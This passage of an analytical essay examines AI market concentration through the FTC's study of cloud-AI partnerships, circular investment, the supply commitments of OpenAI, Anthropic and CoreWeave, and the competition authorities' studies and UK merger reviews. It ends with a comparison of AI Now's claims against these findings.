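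The cloud companies also learned a lot about businesses they competed with. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another regarded its partnership as a temporary arrangement until its own model could compete. Some contracts let engineers work inside the partner company, which one company called the main way to pass on technical knowledge.

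Developers, in turn, got help from the cloud companies' engineers and influenced the design of their chips, and at least one sought training data from its partner's products. At least one cloud company thought it made little sense to spend heavily on both its own models and its partner's. Its partnership may have reduced the number of companies trying to build frontier models, but it also gave the partner more money to build them.

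Switching clouds could be slow. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. A developer that relied on Amazon's or Google's own chips also had to change chips if it left. FTC staff thought these technical obstacles, together with spending commitments and exclusivity, could turn the developers into long-term customers.

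To protect commercial secrets, staff blacked out exact discounts and many company names, and often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a particular term. These findings shouldn't be combined into one typical contract, because the developer that had to keep its models at parity may not be the one whose outputs its partner planned to train on, and perhaps none of the three deals contained all the harshest terms.

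The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or whether the partnerships harmed competition. In a blog post published with the study, they listed the effects of cloud credits, committed spending and egress fees among the questions still to explore. The UK's merger reviews of the same partnerships did not block any of them.

### The two commissioners' objections

Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the study but dissented from its section on possible effects, which covers access to chips and talent, switching costs, and the use of sensitive information. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even the partnerships themselves. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it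 "with tremendous skepticism".

Ferguson was right about the predictions. Staff suggested that a cloud company might limit computing power for its partner's rivals, but they gave no example of one doing so for that reason. However, readers who skip the section will also miss its evidence about things that had already happened, such as OpenAI's slow move to Microsoft's cloud and the start-ups that one cloud company couldn't serve.

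Both commissioners thought the deals could do harm. Ferguson believed AI might be the greatest challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance and wanted the FTC to ensure that the incumbents did not control their potential challengers. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that the study left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI products and markets. She also wanted to know whether contracts between these companies could restrict free speech. The disagreement was mainly about how much one could predict from three contracts.

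### How circular spending works

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for an investment that partly returns to the investor as payment for its services. For example, suppose a cloud company buys $4 billion of shares in a start-up, which must spend $3 billion of the money on the investor's cloud. Providing that computing power costs the investor $1.5 billion.

net outlay = $4 billion − $3 billion + $1.5 billion = $2.5 billion

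The cloud company has spent a net $2.5 billion on $4 billion of shares, and it can report $3 billion of cloud revenue. The start-up has received $3 billion of computing power and $1 billion in cash. If another provider would have charged $2.4 billion for the same computing power, the commitment has cost the start-up $600 million.

The $2.5 billion figure can make the deal look better for the investor than it is. If the start-up would have spent $2 billion on the same cloud anyway, at the same profit margin, the cloud company would have made $1 billion without investing, so the true cost of the start-up's shares is $3.5 billion. If the cloud company's data centres are full and it has to turn away customers who would have paid $3 billion for the same capacity, the shares cost it the full $4 billion. Microsoft said in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, so its saving from circular spending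 may have been small at the time.

Such deals can also mislead shareholders about demand. If the cloud company's annual revenue grew from $50 billion to $60 billion, the start-up's $3 billion would account for 30 percent of the growth. The cloud company would have supplied the computing, but other investors might not have been willing to fund a customer that bought so much.

Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, often for good reasons. A supplier may understand a new customer's business better than a bank does, and it can often reuse or resell the equipment if the customer fails. One cloud company in the FTC study made this point about the infrastructure it would build for its AI partner. The start-up gets computing power it might otherwise be unable to afford.

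In the late 1990s the telephone equipment maker Lucent used this kind of finance, lending heavily to new telephone companies. When many of them failed, it lost both the loans and the customers. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer takes a similar risk, because if the developer failed, the cloud company would lose its investment and need new customers for its data centres.

The AI partnerships differ from ordinary supplier finance mainly because the supplier also competes with its customer. Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's, so it could benefit from seeing Anthropic's revenue or plans. An aircraft maker that lends to an airline does not usually run an airline. Since ordinary supplier finance also returns money to the investor, that return is weak evidence of power over a developer, and exclusivity, parity clauses and access to confidential information are much stronger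 evidence.

### OpenAI's suppliers and investors since the study

Microsoft has since given up much of its exclusivity, so OpenAI can choose among suppliers, but OpenAI has also committed to buy far more from Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider but kept a right of first refusal over new capacity. It gave up that right in October, when OpenAI restructured. Under that month's agreement, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the restructured company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to offer its products on any cloud.

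OpenAI also reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion a few months later, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The Amazon deal closely resembles the ones the FTC studied, except that OpenAI already had several other cloud providers.

Chip makers have begun to finance their customers too. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. That plan was a letter of intent, and Nvidia later agreed to a $30 billion investment. If OpenAI uses some of this money to rent servers from Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia chips for them, part of the investment returns to Nvidia. Someone who read only the contracts between Nvidia and OpenAI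 would not see this, because Oracle isn't a party to them.

In October 2025 AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10 percent of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The deal works like a discount on the chips, given in AMD shares. It also gives Nvidia's main rival a very large customer, so circular finance can make the chip market more competitive.

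OpenAI's payments so far are a better guide to how much it has reduced its dependence than these contracts, many of which cover data centres that were not yet built when the companies signed. Cape Fear Advisors, in the financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, examined an OpenAI income statement in which payments to Microsoft made up about 81 percent of the cost of revenue and close to half of $34 billion in total costs. On those figures, OpenAI still relied heavily on Microsoft, which was both its supplier and its part-owner.

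### CoreWeave's reliance on Microsoft and Nvidia

CoreWeave, which got early access to Nvidia's H100s, is less financially independent than it appears, which makes it weaker evidence that new companies can enter the cloud market. According to its March 2025 share prospectus, it had $1.9 billion in revenue in 2024, 62 percent of it from Microsoft. It lost $863 million that year and owed about $8 billion. Nvidia supplied its GPUs, owned part of the company and was also one of its customers.

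Microsoft reportedly rented some of this capacity to serve OpenAI. CoreWeave could show lenders its contracts with large customers, borrow against its chips, and spend the money on more chips from Nvidia. Microsoft could have put pressure on all of these companies by cutting its orders.

Nvidia has taken on some of CoreWeave's risk. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, until April 2032, any cloud capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell. The agreement was initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia invested another $2 billion in the company in January 2026. The promise to buy unsold capacity makes it safer for CoreWeave to build data centres and for banks to lend it the money. It also supports demand for Nvidia's own chips.

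In 2025 CoreWeave signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta. These deals should make it less dependent on Microsoft, but they do little to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. CoreWeave gives developers another place to rent chips, and it might not have grown so quickly without Nvidia's help. In a count of cloud providers, it would appear as a full competitor to Microsoft, even though Microsoft provided most of its revenue in 2024.

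### Anthropic's purchase commitments

Anthropic published the terms of its largest supply contracts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. These terms include names and amounts, unlike those in the FTC study. The table draws on *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Details of Microsoft's investment come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

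| Supplier | Minimum spending | End of contract | Recent investment | Further financing on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $10 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $5 billion | Up to $15 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Up to $5 billion | – |

Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the computing power. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

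The investments in the table come to at most $55 billion, or about 20 percent of the $276.2 billion Anthropic owes the three companies. Customers and other investors will have to provide most of the rest. The main concern in the deals the FTC studied was that much of an investment would go straight back to the investor. The greater risk for Anthropic now is that its customers spend less while its bills stay the same.

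That risk is considerable. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Sean reported that commitments of $69.8 billion fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate. If revenue fell by half, Anthropic would take in about $34 billion, about $36 billion less than it needs for those commitments alone. Its $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments could cover that annual shortfall for more than three years.

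Amazon's offer of further financing is the closest to circular spending. Zinner explains that Amazon releases the money in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it can recover when they fall due by reducing certain payments it owes Anthropic. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, so Google can hold back money if revenue is too low.

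The investments give Amazon and Google little formal control. Their agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent of Anthropic and Google to 14.99 percent, although each investor can waive its own limit. Anthropic explained in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Any influence the cloud companies have over Anthropic's decisions probably comes from Anthropic's need for their computing power and customers.

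Anthropic warned investors about this dependence. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes its warnings that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that either thing has happened. But they match the concerns about sensitive information in the part of the FTC study that Ferguson told readers to skip.

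Anthropic depends on the cloud companies for sales as well. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reported that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google. In the first nine months of 2026, 48 percent went through its cloud providers. Finding new suppliers of computing power would not change this dependence, since many businesses prefer to buy AI from the cloud company they already use.

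The suppliers have a lot at stake too. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment makes up about 19 percent of the future business that Amazon's cloud customers have under contract. Amazon also reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter that came mainly from its Anthropic shares. Damaging Anthropic would be expensive for Amazon, even if it helped Amazon's own models.

### Whether more suppliers mean less dependence

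Cloud companies no longer dominate Anthropic's funding. In early 2025, FTC staff wrote that they were by far the largest source of both funding and computing power for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), far more than its cloud partners' recent investments. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, before the sale, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion.

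Anthropic's suppliers have also become more varied. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure it has signed for. Anthropic would pay much of the rest to SpaceX and to companies that lease it equipment. It has also spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes the technical barriers that worried the FTC staff less serious for a company of its size.

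Having several suppliers helps a developer most before it signs contracts. A developer with four offers can turn down a demand for exclusivity. But if Anthropic later moved $10 billion of work from Google to Amazon, it would have to pay Amazon and could still owe Google the shortfall on its minimum spending commitment. With long-term minimums at three companies, Anthropic can move new work much more easily than work it has already promised.

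Most of the new suppliers also rely on the same chip companies. SpaceX rents Anthropic computing power that runs on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres, with partners that will provide the buildings and power, and Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom, which has offered up to $42 billion of financing, is Google's partner in making TPUs. Nvidia and Google both need TSMC to manufacture their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend less on any one cloud company than before, but their dependence on a few chip companies has changed much less.

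Smaller developers may have gained very little. In late 2023 one told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI can get them by promising to spend tens of billions of dollars. If their deals with additional suppliers reserve most of the new capacity, start-ups could have more trouble finding a supplier.

Contracts that are easier to leave have risks of their own. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which also develops competing models. The cost would reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the agreements could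 end before the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's is ready. Anthropic would then have to find a lot of computing power in three months, probably from the companies it already depends on.

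## Competition authorities' studies of generative AI

Most AI supply contracts are secret, but competition authorities can learn things about them that advocates can't. Several authorities have studied generative AI, and their findings support much of what AI Now has written about chips and computing power. However, the findings mostly describe potential harm rather than harm that has already happened. None of the studies set out to decide whether corporate power deserves more attention than catastrophic risk.

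### Market studies and advocacy reports

A market study looks at how a whole market works. A competition authority can use it to decide whether to open a case, recommend a change in the law or do nothing. In a formal study, the CMA can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents, and fine those that refuse. The FTC used a similar power to obtain the partnership contracts. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, used its powers of inquiry under the Commercial Code to interview companies about generative AI.

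The CMA's best-known work on AI, which it called an initial review, was less formal. The CMA opened it in May 2023 and relied on public information and on what companies and others said, so its reports are weaker evidence of secret contract terms than the FTC's study.

Unlike a competition authority, AI Now can't demand documents, and it publishes reports to argue for policies. It doesn't have to hear from Amazon or Nvidia first. An authority normally hears from the companies it might later regulate, and they can challenge its binding decisions in court, so it has good reason to be cautious. An authority also has a narrower remit. The CMA left safety, security, privacy, copyright and human rights to the government and other regulators.

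But authorities have interests of their own. In April 2024 the CMA was waiting for Parliament to pass a bill that would give it new powers over large technology companies, and it repeatedly mentioned those powers as a possible response to the risks it described. That doesn't make its analysis wrong, but an authority's evidence needs to be checked as carefully as an advocate's.

### The CMA's first report

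The CMA published *AI Foundation Models* in September 2023. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large models that people can adapt to many different tasks. The CMA heard from more than 70 people and organisations, including developers, businesses that use the models, consumer groups and academics. It looked at how companies develop the models, how other businesses build them into products, and whether consumers can make informed choices about them.

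The CMA counted around 160 foundation models released since 2018, using a catalogue kept by Stanford University. This count doesn't measure the number of competitors, because one company can release several models and, as the CMA pointed out, some were not in use or making money. Google, for example, had already replaced the LaMDA models in its chatbot with PaLM 2.

The CMA described two stylised outcomes, one good and one bad, without claiming that either would happen. In the good one, several independent developers compete to build leading models, and new companies can get the data and computing power they need. Customers can choose between open and closed models and switch easily. In the bad one, only a handful of companies can get the inputs for a leading model, so they can keep their models closed and impose unfair prices and terms. Companies that already dominate other markets, such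 as office software, can also use that position to push their own AI.

The CMA said that how the market developed would depend on whether developers would need data that only a few companies own, whether useful models would have to keep getting larger, whether large companies and early leaders would keep an advantage, and whether good open models would remain available. It noted that a company with many users can use their feedback to improve its next model, but some of the people it consulted said that a finished model does not immediately get better when more people use it. It also noted that an early leader gains experience and a well-known brand, but a latecomer can learn from the leader's mistakes.

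The CMA was less sure than Vipra and Myers West that competitors would need ever larger models. It agreed that, at the time, larger models generally performed better. But it thought many products might need only good performance, which smaller and cheaper models could provide. It also didn't know whether the benefits of scale would last.

Its evidence on training costs was no better than AI Now's. The CMA put the computing cost of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LaMDA rival, LLaMA, at $4 million and that of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, at $100 million. It took these estimates from blog posts, and they are probably not comparable. Meta trained LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Microsoft and Nvidia used only about 270 billion. Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives:

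LLaMA: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

Megatron-Turing NLG: 6 × 530 billion × 270 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

The larger model needed about 1.6 times as many operations, which can't explain a cost 25 times as high. On A100 chips at 40 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, the two runs would have cost about $2.4 million and $3.8 million, so the $100 million is probably closer to the price of buying the hardware. The comparison is therefore poor evidence for the claim the CMA used it to support, that small developers couldn't afford the largest models without significant investment, though that claim may well have been true.

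### The CMA's stronger warning in April 2024

In 2023 the CMA wrote that it "would be concerned" if companies unduly restricted access to data or computing power. Seven months later, in a press release for its update, it said "we have real concerns". In the update itself, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the CMA warned that the sector was developing in ways that risked bad outcomes.

This change came even as companies released many new models. The Stanford catalogue now listed more than 330, including over 120 released since the first report. Adding 120 to the earlier 160 gives only 280, so the catalogue had probably also picked up about 50 older models it had previously missed. The CMA also saw signs that the supply of AI chips might be diversifying, and it called open-source models an important force for competition.

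The CMA was mainly worried about the growing presence of the largest companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple) in several parts of the supply chain, from data and computing power to everyday products. Microsoft was adding AI to Office, Windows and Bing, and Google was adding it to its search engine and office tools. Microsoft had also recently hired the chief executive and other staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up.

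The CMA identified three connected risks. Companies that control chips, data or skilled staff could withhold them from competitors. Companies with popular products could steer users towards their own AI by preinstalling it or bundling it with other software. Partnerships could strengthen both kinds of power.

The CMA also explained why the largest companies might behave this way. AI could threaten their existing businesses. For example, a chatbot that answers questions might draw people away from a search engine. This gives the search engine's owner a reason to weaken new AI developers, and control of computing power or distribution may give it the means. The argument is plausible, but such a company could still find it more profitable to sell computing power to its rivals. The CMA gave no example of a cloud company refusing to supply a developer in order to protect its own models.

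The CMA found more than 90 partnerships that involved Nvidia or one of the five large technology companies, and published a diagram of those with model developers. The diagram shows that the same few companies had connections to many developers, including some that competed with each other. The number of links doesn't measure how much power a company has over its partners, because each link could be an investment, another kind of partnership or both.

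The CMA said it would worry more about a deal if a partner already had power over an important input or a market where businesses sell AI products, if the models were highly capable, or if one partner gained influence over how the other developed and sold its models. It also accepted that independent developers might need partnerships to succeed.

In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, a speech given on the day of the update, the CMA's Sarah Cardell still described the outcome as uncertain. The change in tone is best read as a greater willingness to act before harm occurred. The CMA promised to watch partnerships more closely and use merger reviews more.

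### France's opinion on generative AI

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published its analysis two months after the CMA's update. It opened the inquiry in February 2024 and adopted *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024) on 28 June. The opinion draws on submissions from about 40 companies and other organisations and 10 associations, and on many interviews. It focuses on the development of models and mostly leaves aside how companies sell AI to consumers.

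An opinion of this kind does not decide whether a company broke the law. The Autorité de la concurrence wrote that Nvidia appeared to have a dominant position in the components needed to train foundation models, but it considered it too early to define the relevant markets precisely or calculate market shares. In competition law, a finding of dominance normally requires a defined market, so this statement is a strong suspicion rather than a legal finding.

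Companies told the authority that ordinary processors were no substitute for GPUs, and one estimated that training without them would take 1,000 times as long. According to other contributors, training a leading model with about 70 billion parameters took 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs for a few weeks, and an Nvidia H100 cost €30,000 to €40,000. Buying the chips alone would therefore cost €30 million to €80 million, so most developers had to use a cloud provider. The main exceptions were companies with large data centres of their own, such as Meta, and researchers who could use public supercomputers. A French university team, for example, trained CroissantLLM on the state's Jean Zay machine.

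The authority also reported concerns about Nvidia's CUDA software and its investments in specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave. France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors, wrote that Nvidia's preferred partners could offer GPU access at rates "80% more cost-effective" than those of general cloud companies, and feared that medium-sized cloud companies would be unable to compete. But a start-up that only wants to rent GPUs benefits from the lower price, at least until the favoured suppliers drive out the others. The opinion doesn't establish which effect is larger.

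The largest cloud companies were offering AI start-ups more credits for free computing than they offered other start-ups. Google offered them up to $350,000 over two years, $150,000 more than usual. Amazon offered up to $100,000, plus up to $300,000 for companies that used Amazon's AI chips. Microsoft's limit was $150,000. The authority worried that start-ups would choose a provider for its credits and then find it too expensive or difficult to leave.

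Credits of $350,000 matter much more to companies that adapt models than to those that train large ones. At $2 per chip-hour, they buy 175,000 hours, about 6 percent of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3. The CMA's later, milder view of credits concerned cloud customers in general, so it doesn't contradict the French authority's worry about AI start-ups. French law had also begun to limit credits to one year and ban exclusivity conditions on them.

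Developers trained most models mainly on text and images that were publicly available on the internet. The authority expected privately held data to become more important as publishers brought lawsuits and websites raised their prices. Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth about $250 million over five years. Google also owned YouTube, which gave it a large collection of videos that its competitors couldn't use on the same terms.

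Unlike a chip, the same data can serve several buyers at once. Reddit, for example, signed agreements with both Google and OpenAI. A large payment for data therefore need not shut out competitors unless the contract is exclusive or the price becomes too high for smaller companies. The authority knew of no press publisher that had sold its content to several developers at different prices.

The use of news articles is one of the few areas where the authority had already found misconduct. In March 2024 it fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments it had made to French publishers. One breach was that Google had used their content for its Bard chatbot, now called Gemini, without telling them. Google settled the case and did not contest the facts. The fine also covered breaches unrelated to AI, and the authority did not decide whether Google needed the publishers' permission to use their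 articles in an AI service.

Large companies can attract researchers with high salaries, computing power and well-equipped laboratories. The authority was most concerned about a company hiring a competitor's whole team, as Microsoft did when it took on most of Inflection's 70 employees. A regulator could treat this as a merger or as an attempt to remove a competitor. But the companies the authority consulted had no particular concerns about hiring at the time, so it recommended only that regulators stay alert.

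*Minority stakes.* A company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to compete with it. Suppose Google owns 14 percent of Anthropic and loses to it a customer worth $100 in profit to either company. Google's share of that profit is $14, so its net loss is $86. The effect is small when the stake is small, but the investor may also learn its partner's prices or plans. The authority was especially wary of companies that invest in several competing developers, as Microsoft did with OpenAI and Mistral, and of several large companies investing in the same developer, as Amazon and Google did with Anthropic.

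The authority acknowledged that these investments also give start-ups money and technology they might not get elsewhere. It complained that regulators often lacked the information to tell whether a deal was harmful, which is an important reason its conclusions are less certain on partnerships than on chips.

The opinion ended with ten proposals, most of which needed no new law. The Autorité de la concurrence set them out in a shorter document, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The most far-reaching was that the European Commission consider treating cloud marketplaces for AI models as gatekeeper services under the Digital Markets Act. The authority also proposed watching cloud credits, using competition law quickly where necessary, and asking large companies for more information about their minority investments. It wanted more public supercomputers, with private companies allowed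 to pay for time on them, and better access to training data.

In one proposal, the Autorité de la concurrence asked officials applying the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for AI models and products, to ensure that it did not hold back smaller companies and that the largest ones did not misuse it. AI Now has a similar worry about policies that entrench incumbents. The French authority did not conclude that the Act's rules were a mistake.

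### The joint statement and studies in other countries

In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the FTC issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They named three risks: a few companies controlling key inputs, large companies extending their existing power into AI, and partnerships that make both problems worse. These are almost the same as the three risks in the CMA's April update, which JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) describes the statement as echoing. Since the CMA was a signatory, the statement is good evidence that the authorities agreed on what to watch for, but it added little new evidence that the risks were real.

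The European Commission asked for views on generative AI in January 2024 and published a policy brief that September. The brief covers access to data, chips, computing power and skilled staff, and how companies might restrict that access or tie AI to their existing products. It explains officials' thinking but does not decide any case. In October, competition authorities from the G7 countries adopted a statement on digital competition, expressing a shared commitment to protect competition in AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2024).

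Japan's Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper that same month and a fuller report in June 2025. It divided the market into infrastructure, models and applications, and asked whether companies might restrict access to inputs, favour their own products or use partnerships to acquire skilled staff. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission published a policy report in December 2024 that raised similar concerns about tying and partnerships. Both authorities mainly surveyed possible problems, so their reports can't be used to estimate how often such conduct occurs.

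In its October 2025 market study, the Competition Commission of India gave more attention to how businesses use AI, including the danger that pricing software might lead competitors to charge higher prices without an explicit agreement. It recommended that companies audit their own AI systems for such problems. Such harm could occur even if hundreds of companies built AI models, so the study is less relevant to the concentration argument than its title might suggest.

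The OECD prepared a background note on AI, data and competition for a 2024 meeting. The Autorité de la concurrence drew on it to explain economies of scope, which arise when a company can use the same resource for several products. For example, a company with a search engine can also use its data and engineers to build AI, so it may spend less than a newcomer that has to start from nothing. These savings can make a large company both more efficient and harder to compete with.

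The French authority returned to AI in December 2025 with a study of its energy use and environmental impact. Mondaq's *French Competition Authority's new thinking on how the relationship between artificial intelligence* explains that the authority treated access to energy as an important part of competition between AI companies. Earlier studies had mostly treated energy as a running cost. In 2026 much of the competition authorities' work shifted to investigating particular companies, including through the French and American inquiries into Nvidia and the CMA's investigation of Microsoft's business software.

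### The UK's merger reviews

A merger review is narrower than a market study because it looks at one deal. Under UK law, a deal can count as a merger if it gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, even if nobody buys a whole company, provided that the companies are large enough. In 2024 this generally meant that the target had more than £70 million of annual turnover in the UK, or that the deal gave the companies a combined share of at least 25 percent in supplying some product or service there.

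A deal must pass these tests before the CMA considers whether it could substantially reduce competition. The CMA reached that stage in one of the four reviews below.

| Deal | CMA's decision | Legal ground | Did the CMA assess harm to competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | The deal counted as a merger, but there was no realistic prospect that it would substantially reduce competition | Yes |
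| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The companies did not meet the tests for turnover or share of supply | No |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft already had material influence and had not moved to a higher level of control | No |

The Inflection decision shows that hiring a company's staff can count as a merger in the UK. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired part of the business, but cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot was not a strong competitor.

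The decision on Amazon depended on the size of the companies' business in the UK and did not settle whether Amazon influenced Anthropic. Anthropic's annualised revenue has since grown to tens of billions of dollars, so a similar investment would now be much more likely to qualify for review.

The Microsoft and OpenAI case took the longest, from December 2023 to March 2025. UK law recognises several levels of control, and a move from material influence to actual control of a company's policy counts as a new merger. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken control. One of its reasons was that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power.

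This decision partly supports AI Now's description of the partnership. The CMA found that Microsoft had real influence over OpenAI without owning a majority of its shares, but that this influence fell short of control. The second finding is hard to reconcile with treating OpenAI as simply an extension of Microsoft.

In the three decisions where the CMA lacked jurisdiction, it did not assess how the partnerships affected prices, choice or innovation, so those decisions don't show that the partnerships are harmless. When the CMA announced the Microsoft and OpenAI decision, its executive director for mergers, Joel Bamford, warned against treating it as a clean bill of health. The CMA had already written in April 2024 that some deals outside the merger rules might be problematic, and that companies might have structured some of them to avoid review.

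Germany's competition authority had also concluded in 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the German authority considered Microsoft's influence over OpenAI strong enough to count as a merger, but found too little connection with Germany. The two countries' authorities thus did not review the partnership for different legal reasons, neither of which concerned its effect on competition.

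These outcomes aren't evidence of hidden harm either. A lack of jurisdiction means only that the authority couldn't apply a particular law. The one review that tested for harm, which concerned Inflection, found it unlikely. But Inflection was a much weaker company than OpenAI or Anthropic, so we can't infer what a full review of the larger partnerships would have found.

### Sources that authorities and advocates share

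Regulators and advocacy groups often relied on the same sources in these studies, so agreement between them may not be two independent pieces of evidence. The CMA cited a 2023 paper on open-source AI by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker to show that companies use the word "open" in different ways. The Autorité de la concurrence cited the same paper when discussing how companies might use open models to extend their market power. The Autorité also cited the Open Markets Institute on Amazon's access to health data.

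An authority can reasonably cite researchers who also campaign. But if AI Now then cited these passages as official support, it would partly be quoting its own people. Vipra and Myers West also cited the authorities, using the French cloud study and Ofcom's work to support their claims about cloud concentration.

The most quoted figures often come from a single source. Both CMA reports took their counts of models from Stanford's catalogue. The CMA took its $13 billion figure for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI from news reports, and the FTC's similar total also came from reports and announcements. The French authority based its diagram of investments on one by the financial data company S&P Global and added findings from its own research. If one of these sources is wrong, the mistake can appear in several official documents.

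The authorities also heard from many of the same kinds of companies. The French authority quoted most contributors anonymously, so readers can't tell whether a complaint about Microsoft came from an independent developer or a competitor such as another cloud company. Start-ups that want cheaper computing have an interest in describing the market as closed, and the largest companies in describing it as competitive.

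The most independent evidence is what the authorities gathered themselves. The FTC read the partnership contracts, the CMA examined individual deals in its merger reviews, and the French authority made its finding about Google and news publishers in a separate enforcement case. This evidence deserves more weight than the general statements of concern, though it covers far fewer companies.

### AI Now's claims compared with the studies

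In the table, "corroborated" means that at least one authority reached much the same conclusion, and "qualified" means that authorities supported only part of the claim or disagreed about it.

| AI Now's claim | Result | What the authorities found |
|---|---|---|
| AI depends on a few suppliers of chips and computing power | Corroborated | The CMA and the Autorité de la concurrence both described Nvidia as the leading supplier and cloud companies as the main source of computing power. Neither calculated shares of the AI chip market. |
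| Nvidia's software makes it hard to switch chips | Corroborated | The Autorité de la concurrence reported heavy dependence on CUDA, though it also saw alternatives beginning to emerge. |
| Cloud credits tie start-ups to large companies | Qualified | The Autorité de la concurrence saw a serious risk for AI start-ups. The CMA found no current harm in British cloud services. |
| Open-source AI offers no escape from concentration | Qualified | Open models lower the cost of adapting and using AI, but do much less for a company that wants to train its own. The CMA considered them important for competition. |
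| Competitors must build ever larger models | Qualified | The CMA thought that this might happen, but that smaller models could serve many customers. |
| Partnerships give large companies profound control over AI | Qualified | The CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and that Google lacked even material influence over Anthropic. |
| Government policies can entrench the largest companies | Qualified | The Autorité de la concurrence warned that large companies might misuse the AI Act, but it did not measure the effect of any policy. |
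| Large companies steer the direction of AI research | Not examined | The studies covered access to researchers and computing power. They did not test whether research would have taken a different course without the large companies. |
| Corporate power deserves the attention now given to catastrophic risk | Not examined | The CMA expressly left safety to others, and no authority compared the two dangers. |

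## Evidence of entry, falling prices and open models

Most of the competition authorities' warnings about AI models date from 2023 and 2024. Since then, dozens of developers have entered the market, prices have dropped, and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. Critics of the concentration argument see these changes as proof that AI is competitive. Their case is strong for models but much weaker for the chips and data centres that models run on.

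### New developers and new leaders

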